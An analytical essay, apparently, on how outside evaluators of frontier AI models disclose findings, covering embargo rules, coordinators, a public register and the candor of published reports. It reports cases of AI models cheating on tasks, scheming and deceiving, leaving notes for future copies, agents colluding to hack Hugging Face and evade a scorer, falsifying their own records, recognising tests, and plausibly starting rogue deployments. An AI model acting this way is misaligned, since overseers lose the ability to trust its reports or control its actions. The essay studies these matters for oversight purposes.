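- details of attacks on safeguards that would help someone repeat them
- enough of the test material to stop developers from training future models on it.

An evaluator can still describe how it built and checked a secret set of questions, and perhaps add harmless invented examples. The Canadian institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets an account that doesn't help attackers, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get more under controls, and the developer may need the full details to fix the model.

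All of these reasons concern misuse or the validity of the test. The institute's list doesn't include trade secrets or embarrassment to a company. SecureBio does redact protected intellectual property, but it doesn't let developers remove a result because it is unfavorable. It decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish by using an existing set of requests that models should refuse, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or by doing both, so the developer is not the only judge.

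SecureBio also withholds information from developers. It gives them summary statistics so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and it never shares some of its test items with anyone. In software security, by contrast, the finder normally sends the vendor everything needed to reproduce the flaw. If a developer learns exactly which prompts exposed a deceptive model, it can train the model to behave well on those prompts, and nobody can then use them to check whether the model is still deceptive.

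Government institutes have agreed on less than the Canadian post covers. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, which deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do. It recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were switched on and consider keeping questions or answers private. It excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of a model's tendencies, two areas where decisions about disclosure are especially hard. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the Canadian post as one member's contribution. The post also does not address how long a developer may delay publication.

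### A rule for each kind of finding

**A way past safeguards** is the finding most like a software flaw. The evaluator can demonstrate it, the developer can often block it, and published instructions would help criminals. A private report followed by a fixed disclosure deadline suits it well. At the deadline, the evaluator could say what kind of harm the method made possible, roughly how much skill and time it took, and whether it still works. The instructions can stay secret for longer, perhaps permanently, because a slight variation may still work on the repaired model.

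If a tester's method also works on rival models, all the affected developers need the same warning and the same publication date, as in an embargo on a flaw in shared code. A few weeks would probably be enough for hosted models, since OpenAI and UK AISI found and repaired weaknesses in roughly weekly rounds in 2025. Waiting achieves much less for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer can improve the next version but can't make anyone delete the old one.

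A dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, can't be patched in the ordinary sense, but the developer can withhold the model, add safeguards or restrict who uses it. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). From this announcement, the public could learn how serious the capability was without being shown how to use it.

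A repair period makes little sense for findings about what a model can do. The evaluator's overall judgment should come out by launch, when customers and governments have to decide how to respond, but the dangerous questions and answers should stay secret. A longer delay may be justified while the model is still internal, because news of an unusual ability could attract thieves. That risk would be a reason to allow time to improve security, and perhaps to give the government an early private warning.

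A tendency such as deception calls for a different balance, because telling people that a model invents safety checks gives an attacker little help and warns customers not to trust the model's account of its own work. It also lets other developers look for the same fault. The evaluator needs to keep some test prompts private, and the developer needs a chance to point out mistakes in the method. About 30 days seems enough for both. A developer that wants longer to retrain the model can say so publicly, next to the finding.

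If a model has already been released, publishing a finding early lets customers change how they use it while the developer works on a repair. Developers might object that early publication punishes them for problems they are still solving. The evaluator can reduce the unfairness by naming the version it tested and adding the results of any later test.

**A failure in the developer's own process** looks more like an accident than a software flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its account of the July attack on Hugging Face, said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. A patch can't undo a late reaction, so the company can only learn from it, as can others if they hear about it.

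Some process failures include a flaw that someone could exploit. When METR discovered that one setting could hide agents' activity from Anthropic's monitoring, the company had good reason to close that gap before anyone described it in detail. The technical part of such a finding can follow the disclosure rules for software flaws. If staff saw a warning and ignored it, the evaluator should tell the board at once and publish after giving the company a short period to reply. If the evaluator learned this in a confidential interview, an account of who ignored the warning may identify the employee who mentioned it, so the evaluator may have to leave out names, dates or job titles.

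### One finding under four rules

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example finds invented safety checks in a checkpoint on March 10, 2027, and reports them the same day. Ten days later, OpenAI launches a different version, which still invents results, though less often.

| Rule | When the evaluator may publish | What the public knows on launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | When OpenAI consents, which may be never | Whatever OpenAI has put in its system card or approved |
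| 30-day notice | April 9, with or without consent | Whatever OpenAI has disclosed |
| 90-day deadline | June 8, with or without consent | Whatever OpenAI has disclosed |
| Embargo ending at launch | March 20 | OpenAI's system card and the evaluator's own report |

Readers might see the same system card on launch day under the first three rules, but OpenAI's incentives would differ. Under the 30-day rule, the company would know that the evaluator could contradict a misleading card within three weeks. Under the 90-day deadline, customers could use the model for 80 days before they read the evaluator's account. With an approval right, OpenAI could leave the finding out of the card and also stop the evaluator from publishing it.

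The embargo gives the public the most information when that information is most useful. SecureBio already does something similar by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where public disclosure is appropriate. But ten days is short, so the evaluator might not have tested the launched version, and OpenAI might not have finished checking the method. If the finding had been a way around safeguards, the evaluator would also have had to withhold the instructions on March 20, because a fix might not have been ready.

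An embargo tied only to launch also lets the developer decide when it ends. If OpenAI postponed the launch until September, the embargo would last until September too. If OpenAI used the model only internally, the embargo would never end. A rule could end the embargo at launch or 90 days after the report, whichever came first, which in this example would be June 8 at the latest. If the model was still unreleased on that date, the evaluator could describe the behavior but leave out details that revealed the developer's plans.

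When a finding arrives just before launch, the evaluator could publish a short notice on launch day and the full report later. The notice might say that a checkpoint had invented safety checks, that tests of the launched version were under way, and that the report would appear on April 9. Project Zero's early notices about software flaws serve a related purpose but give no technical details. A notice that left out the kind of problem and its severity could cause more alarm than the finding deserved.

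OpenAI has accepted the principle of a repair period, but Constantin's description of it in September gave no length. Whether the period is 30 or 90 days could matter a great deal to an evaluator that finds a problem shortly before a launch.

### OpenAI's rule for other companies' flaws

OpenAI is itself a finder when its staff or models discover flaws in someone else's software. Its policy for such cases, first announced in June 2025, contains the sentence "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." By default, OpenAI reports privately and publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may also publish if:

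- there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw
- contacting the vendor may be futile, for example because nobody answers
- the vendor is unlikely to take suitable action, or has not shown enough diligence after a warning
- publication is essential to protect the rights, safety, security or property of OpenAI, its users or others, or the public interest
- the law requires it.

The company can also warn government agencies and coordination centers without the vendor's consent. The policy gives vendors no enforceable rights, and the company reserves the right to depart from it.

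OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) justifies the lack of a deadline as friendly to software developers. The company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Anthropic and Project Zero later shortened their deadlines in response to the same growth in discovered flaws. OpenAI's reason is plausible for a few difficult repairs, but it could have set a standard deadline and allowed exceptions.

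The policy also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments for approving what evaluators publish, which is that its approval helps ensure accuracy. OpenAI checks its own reports by having a security engineer review each one before it goes to the vendor. If a person found the flaw, a second engineer does the review. The vendor can comment, but OpenAI doesn't need its consent to consider a report accurate. An evaluator could likewise have another qualified person check its work and then invite OpenAI to respond.

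If the evaluator in March had the freedom OpenAI keeps for itself, it could publish after the launch once it judged that doing so was essential to customers' safety, or that OpenAI hadn't been diligent enough. The evaluator's confidential access is a reason to protect trade secrets, but a poor reason to let OpenAI alone decide whether a delay has become unreasonable.

OpenAI's more recent practice better suits problems that affect many companies. In October 2026 it described two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company, Wiz, found both independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while OpenAI and other companies prepared protections before the details became public.

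From this experience OpenAI drew up a five-stage plan, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a repair and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. The organizations most affected get early notice so that they can prepare.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators once the plans are settled.
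5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide which organizations learn of a flaw early, based on whether each one protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group reconsiders the schedule if attackers use the flaw, someone leaks it, a public patch reveals it or slow repairs leave users in more danger. OpenAI asked for advice on how long the embargo should last and did not set a length.

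Much of this would work for a method that defeats several developers' safeguards. The main difficulty is who would make the final decision. PHP's maintainers could make it because everyone depended on the same code, but competing AI developers have no common maintainer. Each would have to repair its own model, and each might prefer a publication date that suited its next launch.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

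On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. The companies had found the weaknesses separately, reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect the US government's standards for quantum-resistant cryptography and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timeline of discovery.

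Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, and described Anthropic's attacks on both. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, whereas the weaknesses announced in December were in cryptography that already protected the internet.

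The companies had good reasons to withhold the methods. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so a 90-day deadline could have passed long before most users were safe. Even naming the affected algorithm might have shown attackers where to look. But the companies acknowledged that other laboratories could make similar advances, and the two companies had found weaknesses separately. Secrecy may therefore give defenders some time, but no one knows how much.

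The downside was confusion, much of which came before the joint statement. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic had announced a separate theoretical attack on two of the new quantum-resistant standards. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) cited private reports from AI companies and called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to understand the warnings, and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger.

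With the findings unpublished, rumors spread that attackers might soon be able to break into banks and large parts of the internet, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Even after the companies' statement, outsiders didn't know whether the findings broke any standard or only weakened the assumptions behind it. The companies did tell organizations to move to the new standards faster, and both promised to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

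A brief notice about an AI model could cause similar confusion. If an evaluator announced only a "serious problem" before launch, readers might imagine anything from a factual error to a model that could help build a weapon. The evaluator could prevent much of this by stating the kind of finding, its severity, the version affected, any precautions users should take and the date of the next report. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for a fuller account. They also said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", which outsiders can't check without the timeline. A neutral body could have kept the dates private and confirmed later whether the companies had acted quickly.

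### A neutral coordinator

CERT/CC performs a similar role for software, and it can publish even if the vendor disagrees. For AI models, a coordinator could check an evaluator's report, warn every affected developer on the same day and set the publication date. It could also decide which companies that build on the models should get early notice, using criteria like those in OpenAI's plan for PHP. An evaluator would then have less reason to fear that one developer would punish it for insisting on a deadline.

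Government institutes are obvious candidates to coordinate disclosure. The Canadian institute already suggests sending sensitive details of successful attacks to members of the international network as well as to developers. The institutes have some experience with dangerous tests, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a government might want to keep a useful hacking method for itself. A nonprofit coordinator would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would need funding from sources other than the developers it might have to criticize, and enough security to protect its collection of attack methods from criminals.

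A coordinator also can't permit a disclosure that the evaluator's contract forbids. Sending an unreleased model's results to a third party without consent could breach OpenAI's supplier terms, for example. Either the contract would have to name the coordinator as a permitted recipient, or a law would have to protect the report. The coordinator could enforce a disclosure date, but it couldn't judge a dispute between the developer and the evaluator over the result unless the developer let it or another tester examine the checkpoint.

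Sending every finding through a coordinating body would waste its time. A deceptive tendency in one company's model usually doesn't affect other developers directly, so the evaluator can report it to that company under an agreed deadline. The coordinating body would be most useful for weaknesses shared by several models and for disputes over whether a detail is too dangerous to publish.

### A public register of findings

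CVE numbers let people follow a software flaw across news reports, patches and products. OpenAI doesn't assign them to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other problems with model behavior, so someone who wants to know whether an evaluator's finding about GPT-5 also appeared in a later model has to compare separate reports and system cards.

A register could number each finding and record its type, the model version, the report date, the planned publication date and the result of any later test. The standard flaw report that researchers proposed in 2025 could supply much of this information. If a developer had reduced a behavior but not eliminated it, the register would need to give the old and new rates under the same test instead of labeling it "fixed". An evaluator that withheld its prompts could still link to a description of how it chose them.

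The register would be especially useful for findings that are never published. An entry might show, for example, that an evaluator reported a serious problem on March 10 and that OpenAI refused permission to publish. Readers would then know that the report existed, which they can't learn from OpenAI's list of approved reports. The developer would have to agree to such entries in advance, because the contract terms and the existence of an unreleased model may both be confidential. Entries could stay private until the model launches, or until a fixed date if it never does.

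People could easily misuse the register's totals. A developer that invited ten evaluators would probably collect more entries than one that invited none, even if its models were safer. The totals would also depend heavily on whether someone counted candidate flaws, confirmed flaws or repairs, as the arguments over Anthropic's ledger of software flaws show. The register could reduce the first problem by listing the tests that found nothing and the access each evaluator had, so that readers didn't mistake a short list of problems for a good record.

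## Whether existing arrangements produce candid findings

Until such a register exists, outsiders can judge the present system only by published reports. Some are sharply critical, which shows that evaluators could be candid under the terms of those projects. But withheld findings usually leave no public trace, so the critical reports can't show that candor is typical.

### Two histories behind one public record

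Suppose a reader finds ten published reports on unreleased models, and six of them contain a serious criticism. Either of these invented histories could lie behind them:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements, each producing one report | 11 | 35 |
| Critical reports written | 6 | 30 |
| Critical reports published | 6 | 6 |
| Other reports written | 5 | 5 |
| Other reports published | 4 | 4 |
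| Reports withheld | 1 | 25 |
| Share of critical reports that the public can read | 100% | 20% |

In history B, developers kept four out of five critical reports from the public. Yet 60% of the published reports are critical in both histories, so a reader might reasonably call the system candid in either case. The reader couldn't tell which history was true by studying the ten published reports more closely, because the histories differ only in the unpublished ones.

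The table also leaves out milder forms of suppression. A developer may allow a report but remove one finding, or an evaluator may drop a claim because it expects an argument.

The published criticisms are also not a random sample, because a developer loses little by allowing criticism of a fault it has already fixed or an accident already in the news. A report that contradicts what the developer is currently telling the public is better evidence of candor, because the developer had more reason to stop it.

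### What companies did about published findings

The largest count so far deals with what happens after publication. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which came out on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. They then narrowed the findings down:

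| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Reports published from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no adequate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

A finding counted as adverse if it rested on empirical evidence and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. An adequate response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received an adequate response. The team also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse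 findings, with binding action in just one case.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 dangers behind the 86% figure. A developer that quietly retrained its model after reading a report would fail the test, as would one that announced a new safeguard without saying what prompted it. The Belfer Center team itself concludes that public evidence of consistent responses is limited.

The 211 adverse findings on record show that plenty of criticism reaches the public. But the count can't show what share of pre-release findings survived a developer's review, because it pools different kinds of tester, and academics can usually study a released model without asking permission. The count also makes a developer's tolerance of criticism a little less impressive, since a company that can let a damaging finding pass without a public answer has less reason to fight its publication.

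### Reports on unreleased models in 2025 and 2026

Six well-known reports came out under quite different terms:

| Report | What the evaluator could use | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | The model, for about three weeks before release | No approval right, by METR's later account |
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | One early snapshot | Anthropic published the findings in its own system card |
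| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | The model for about three weeks, its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning and internal information | No approval right, but companies could redact, or withdraw silently |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and interviews with researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms |
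| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Scores for unreleased models, training data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |

METR reported that o3 was more inclined than earlier models to cheat on its tasks, and that it tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of attempts. OpenAI mentioned the cheating in its own system card. METR's findings on GPT-5 were milder. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the routes METR had studied, though the model's reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized a test. METR added that its other published reports, unlike this one, had not needed a company's approval. OpenAI had little reason to block a broadly reassuring conclusion, so the GPT-5 report is very weak evidence of how the company would have used its veto on an alarming one.

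Apollo reached a much harsher finding and advised Anthropic not to release the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions.

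That disclosure was candid, and Anthropic could easily have left it out. But it concerned a version that customers would never use, and it came with good news about the version they would use. The published assessment covered only the early snapshot, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word for the repair.

### Four companies in one report

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether the AI agents that developers were using internally in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this to get substantially worse within months.

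No company could veto that conclusion. METR sent participants a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information the participants supplied. METR described these terms as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some reports for approval.

METR was also unusually frank about what it had left out. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

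The first of these admissions may matter little to readers, because a careful author would drop a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. The lack of comparisons matters more, because a warning about the whole industry doesn't show a customer or a regulator which company has the weakest controls, and no single company has to answer for it. The companies could also leave without public notice, so a reader who sees four names can't tell whether METR started with four.

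### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best evidence of candor comes from METR's lesser-known reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In May, METR (2026) replied that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

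METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and published two versions of its review, one covering the report as first received and the other covering the expected revision. It advised readers to start with the original version, which showed what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

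Even here METR's scrutiny had a gap. Anthropic's case rested substantially on private material, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the public report. It had gone further in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, read the unredacted original and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

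METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. These reviews contradicted the developer on current matters, so they are harder to explain as criticism that was harmless to Anthropic. However, they come from one evaluator and concern one company.

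The same pair also worked under tighter terms that year. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text in the system card. METR had ten business days with the model and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. A reader who knew that METR had freely criticized Anthropic's risk report in May might wrongly assume it had the same freedom in September.

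### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

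OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, and on July 8 one of them began leaving messages there. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the store as a message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. They believed the remaining obstacle was an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

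To learn how the scorer worked, agents looked for Hugging Face login details, hoping to find records of earlier tests there. On July 10, one found working credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

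Some agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had actually run another. The cases they found were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI helped the investigators reach these very unfavorable findings. It gave them raw reasoning and about $400,000 worth of model use for analysis, and let them talk with nine researchers, whom they called forthcoming. It also published its own report, which drew in part on their work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that in September both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after the recent incidents. The companies were responding to the incidents themselves, so the slowdowns don't show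 that the outside report changed anything.

What the investigators could examine was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had broken into its own and others' systems
- how the behavior arose in training
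- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

Some of the excluded matters were important. OpenAI itself disclosed, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. It also said the agents had continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The public therefore got a candid and detailed account of what the models had done, but much less independent evidence about the company's own actions and failures to act.

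OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. It also gave feedback that led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Changes of emphasis can matter as much as redactions, because readers are less likely to notice an alarming fact deep in a report than in its summary. The investigators disclosed these changes, but readers who haven't seen the earlier drafts can't tell whether the changes softened anything.

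The attack was already public before the investigators published, so OpenAI could no longer keep it secret. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had broken into other organizations' systems. But he points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. An investigation that begins after a company's disclosure can test its accuracy, but can't show how many similar incidents the company never disclosed.

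### Anthropic's research speed

METR's study of Anthropic is a stronger test because it contradicted the company's public position on a sensitive subject. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

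METR's own study asked how fast Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with clear goals, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR team settled on about twice as fast, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how the estimate changes with the method:

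| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also judged, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. Hiring and other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

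Readers needed the redacted evidence because the public benchmarks did not settle the matter. The two ends of the range, 1.1 and 2.9, have very different implications for how soon AI might largely automate its own development, and METR chose between them based partly on material that Anthropic removed. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". By METR's account, much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

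Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models safely, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. The concern about other laboratories is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much text was removed for each reason.

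News coverage repeated the study's main conclusion without its evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. NPR noted that the study had prompted calls for new regulation. Anthropic therefore let METR publish a conclusion that could lead to laws it did not want. But Anthropic's chief executive had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, so the finding also supported an argument the company was making.

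Brinsa writes that METR kept control of its conclusions while Anthropic "kept control of the evidence". Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

### Tests too short or too private to report

The six reports exist because their evaluators had enough time and information to say something. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, names Apollo, METR and the American government center among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests. A short deadline can prevent evaluators from reaching a finding at all, which can protect a developer from criticism as effectively as a veto, whether or not anyone intends it to. Apollo, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had no assessment to suppress.

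Some tests produced no public results. When Stein-Perlman surveyed the field in 2024, Google DeepMind had shared no results from UK AISI's testing of its Gemini models. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the tests found nothing or that the institute thought the details too dangerous to publish.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, of which the developers ran 68% themselves. The outside evaluations come from the same small group of organizations across developers. These findings give only a rough idea of how little outside testing readers can see, because a card lists only what its developer chose to cite. Brundage and colleagues similarly found that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

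### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on its staff to tell them where to look. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over an allegation that they had shared confidential information with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR. The three said afterward that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators.

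The argument on OpenAI's side is that employees have no authority to show an evaluator material the agreement doesn't cover. A company can't keep control of its secrets if each employee, however well-intentioned, decides alone what else an evaluator should see. Developers would also offer evaluators less access if they expected staff to go beyond the agreed terms.

The argument for the employees is that a contact's job is to help evaluators understand what happened, and the boundary of an investigation may be unclear while it is under way. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself expanded the data twice. If a company punishes staff for misjudging the boundary, their colleagues will say as little as possible.

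An allegation doesn't establish what the three shared or whether METR was entitled to it, and the dismissals alone don't prove that OpenAI was punishing candor. To decide between the two accounts, it would help to know what the information was, whether METR's agreement covered it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. Even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more guarded. The nine researchers who spoke openly to METR in the summer might be more careful now, which could make a later report less informative even if OpenAI redacted nothing.

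### Tests that need no permission

When a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can download it, run it on their own machines and publish whatever they find. CAISI, the American government center, did this in September 2025 with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported bluntly that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

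The reports that needed consent look cautious next to CAISI's, which named the company, ranked its models against rivals and gave the failure rates. METR avoided comparing companies in its four-company study. The difference is probably due in part to CAISI's report not being subject to the developer's review.

The need for a developer's permission can't explain all of the difference in how bluntly evaluators report problems. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in showing that American models are better than Chinese ones, so its bluntness about DeepSeek doesn't show that it would be as blunt about an American company. DeepSeek's models may also have been worse. A fairer comparison would look at how often one evaluator reports serious problems in models it can test freely and in models it needs permission to test. METR has tested both kinds, but the models and the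 questions differ, the models in ability, so even that comparison would be rough.

DeepSeek's weights also show only how the finished model behaves, not how the company trained it or monitors its own agents. Outside testers have so far rarely had both deep access and the freedom to publish.

### From access to evidence

After the companies promised to give evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results would be useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters for judging candor, because an evaluator may report honestly on material that can't support a conclusion.

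The Hugging Face investigation shows the difference. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could read the agents' raw reasoning but could not tell whether the selection was typical. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their set. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which allowed them to treat the transcripts as evidence about the whole incident.

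The AI model that did most of the reading had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Cotra sees a deeper problem in the lack of standards for auditing AI companies. Financial auditors check standardized claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't make claims about loss of control in a form that anyone can cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may pass a developer's alignment tests because it learned in training to game them. She thinks evidence about risk should be public because the field can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on private judgment.

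Her argument makes the redactions at Anthropic look worse than they would in a mature field. Readers of a company's audited accounts know roughly what the auditor checked and how. There is no standard method for reaching a judgment like METR's that AI causes about 80% of a speedup, so other researchers can't correct the reasoning without seeing the evidence. Even when an evaluator is completely candid about its opinion, the public may be unable to tell whether that opinion is right.

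### Records that would settle the question

The public can't distinguish history A from history B today, but fairly simple records could. Evaluators or a neutral body would need to log every engagement when it begins, before anyone knows what the test will find. If they logged only finished reports, a silent withdrawal would remain invisible. The useful entries would be:

- the developer, the evaluator, the dates and the general subject
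- requests for access that the developer refused
- whether a report came out, when, and if not, why not
- the number of redactions the developer requested, the number the evaluator contested, and the number that affected a conclusion
- whether either side ended the work early.

In history A the log would list 11 engagements and ten published reports, and in history B it would list 35 engagements and the same ten reports. The larger gap in history B would raise suspicion but wouldn't prove suppression, because the missing 25 might have been routine tests with nothing to report. Someone both sides trust would have to read and classify the unpublished reports. In history B that person would find that 80% of the ordinary reports were public but only 20% of the critical ones, a difference that would be hard to explain innocently.

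Counts of redactions can also mislead, because ten deleted customer names matter less than one deleted paragraph about a failed safeguard. METR already states whether redactions affected its conclusions, which is more informative than a count, but it is then judging an outcome it helped to negotiate. An independent reader could check a sample of the redactions.

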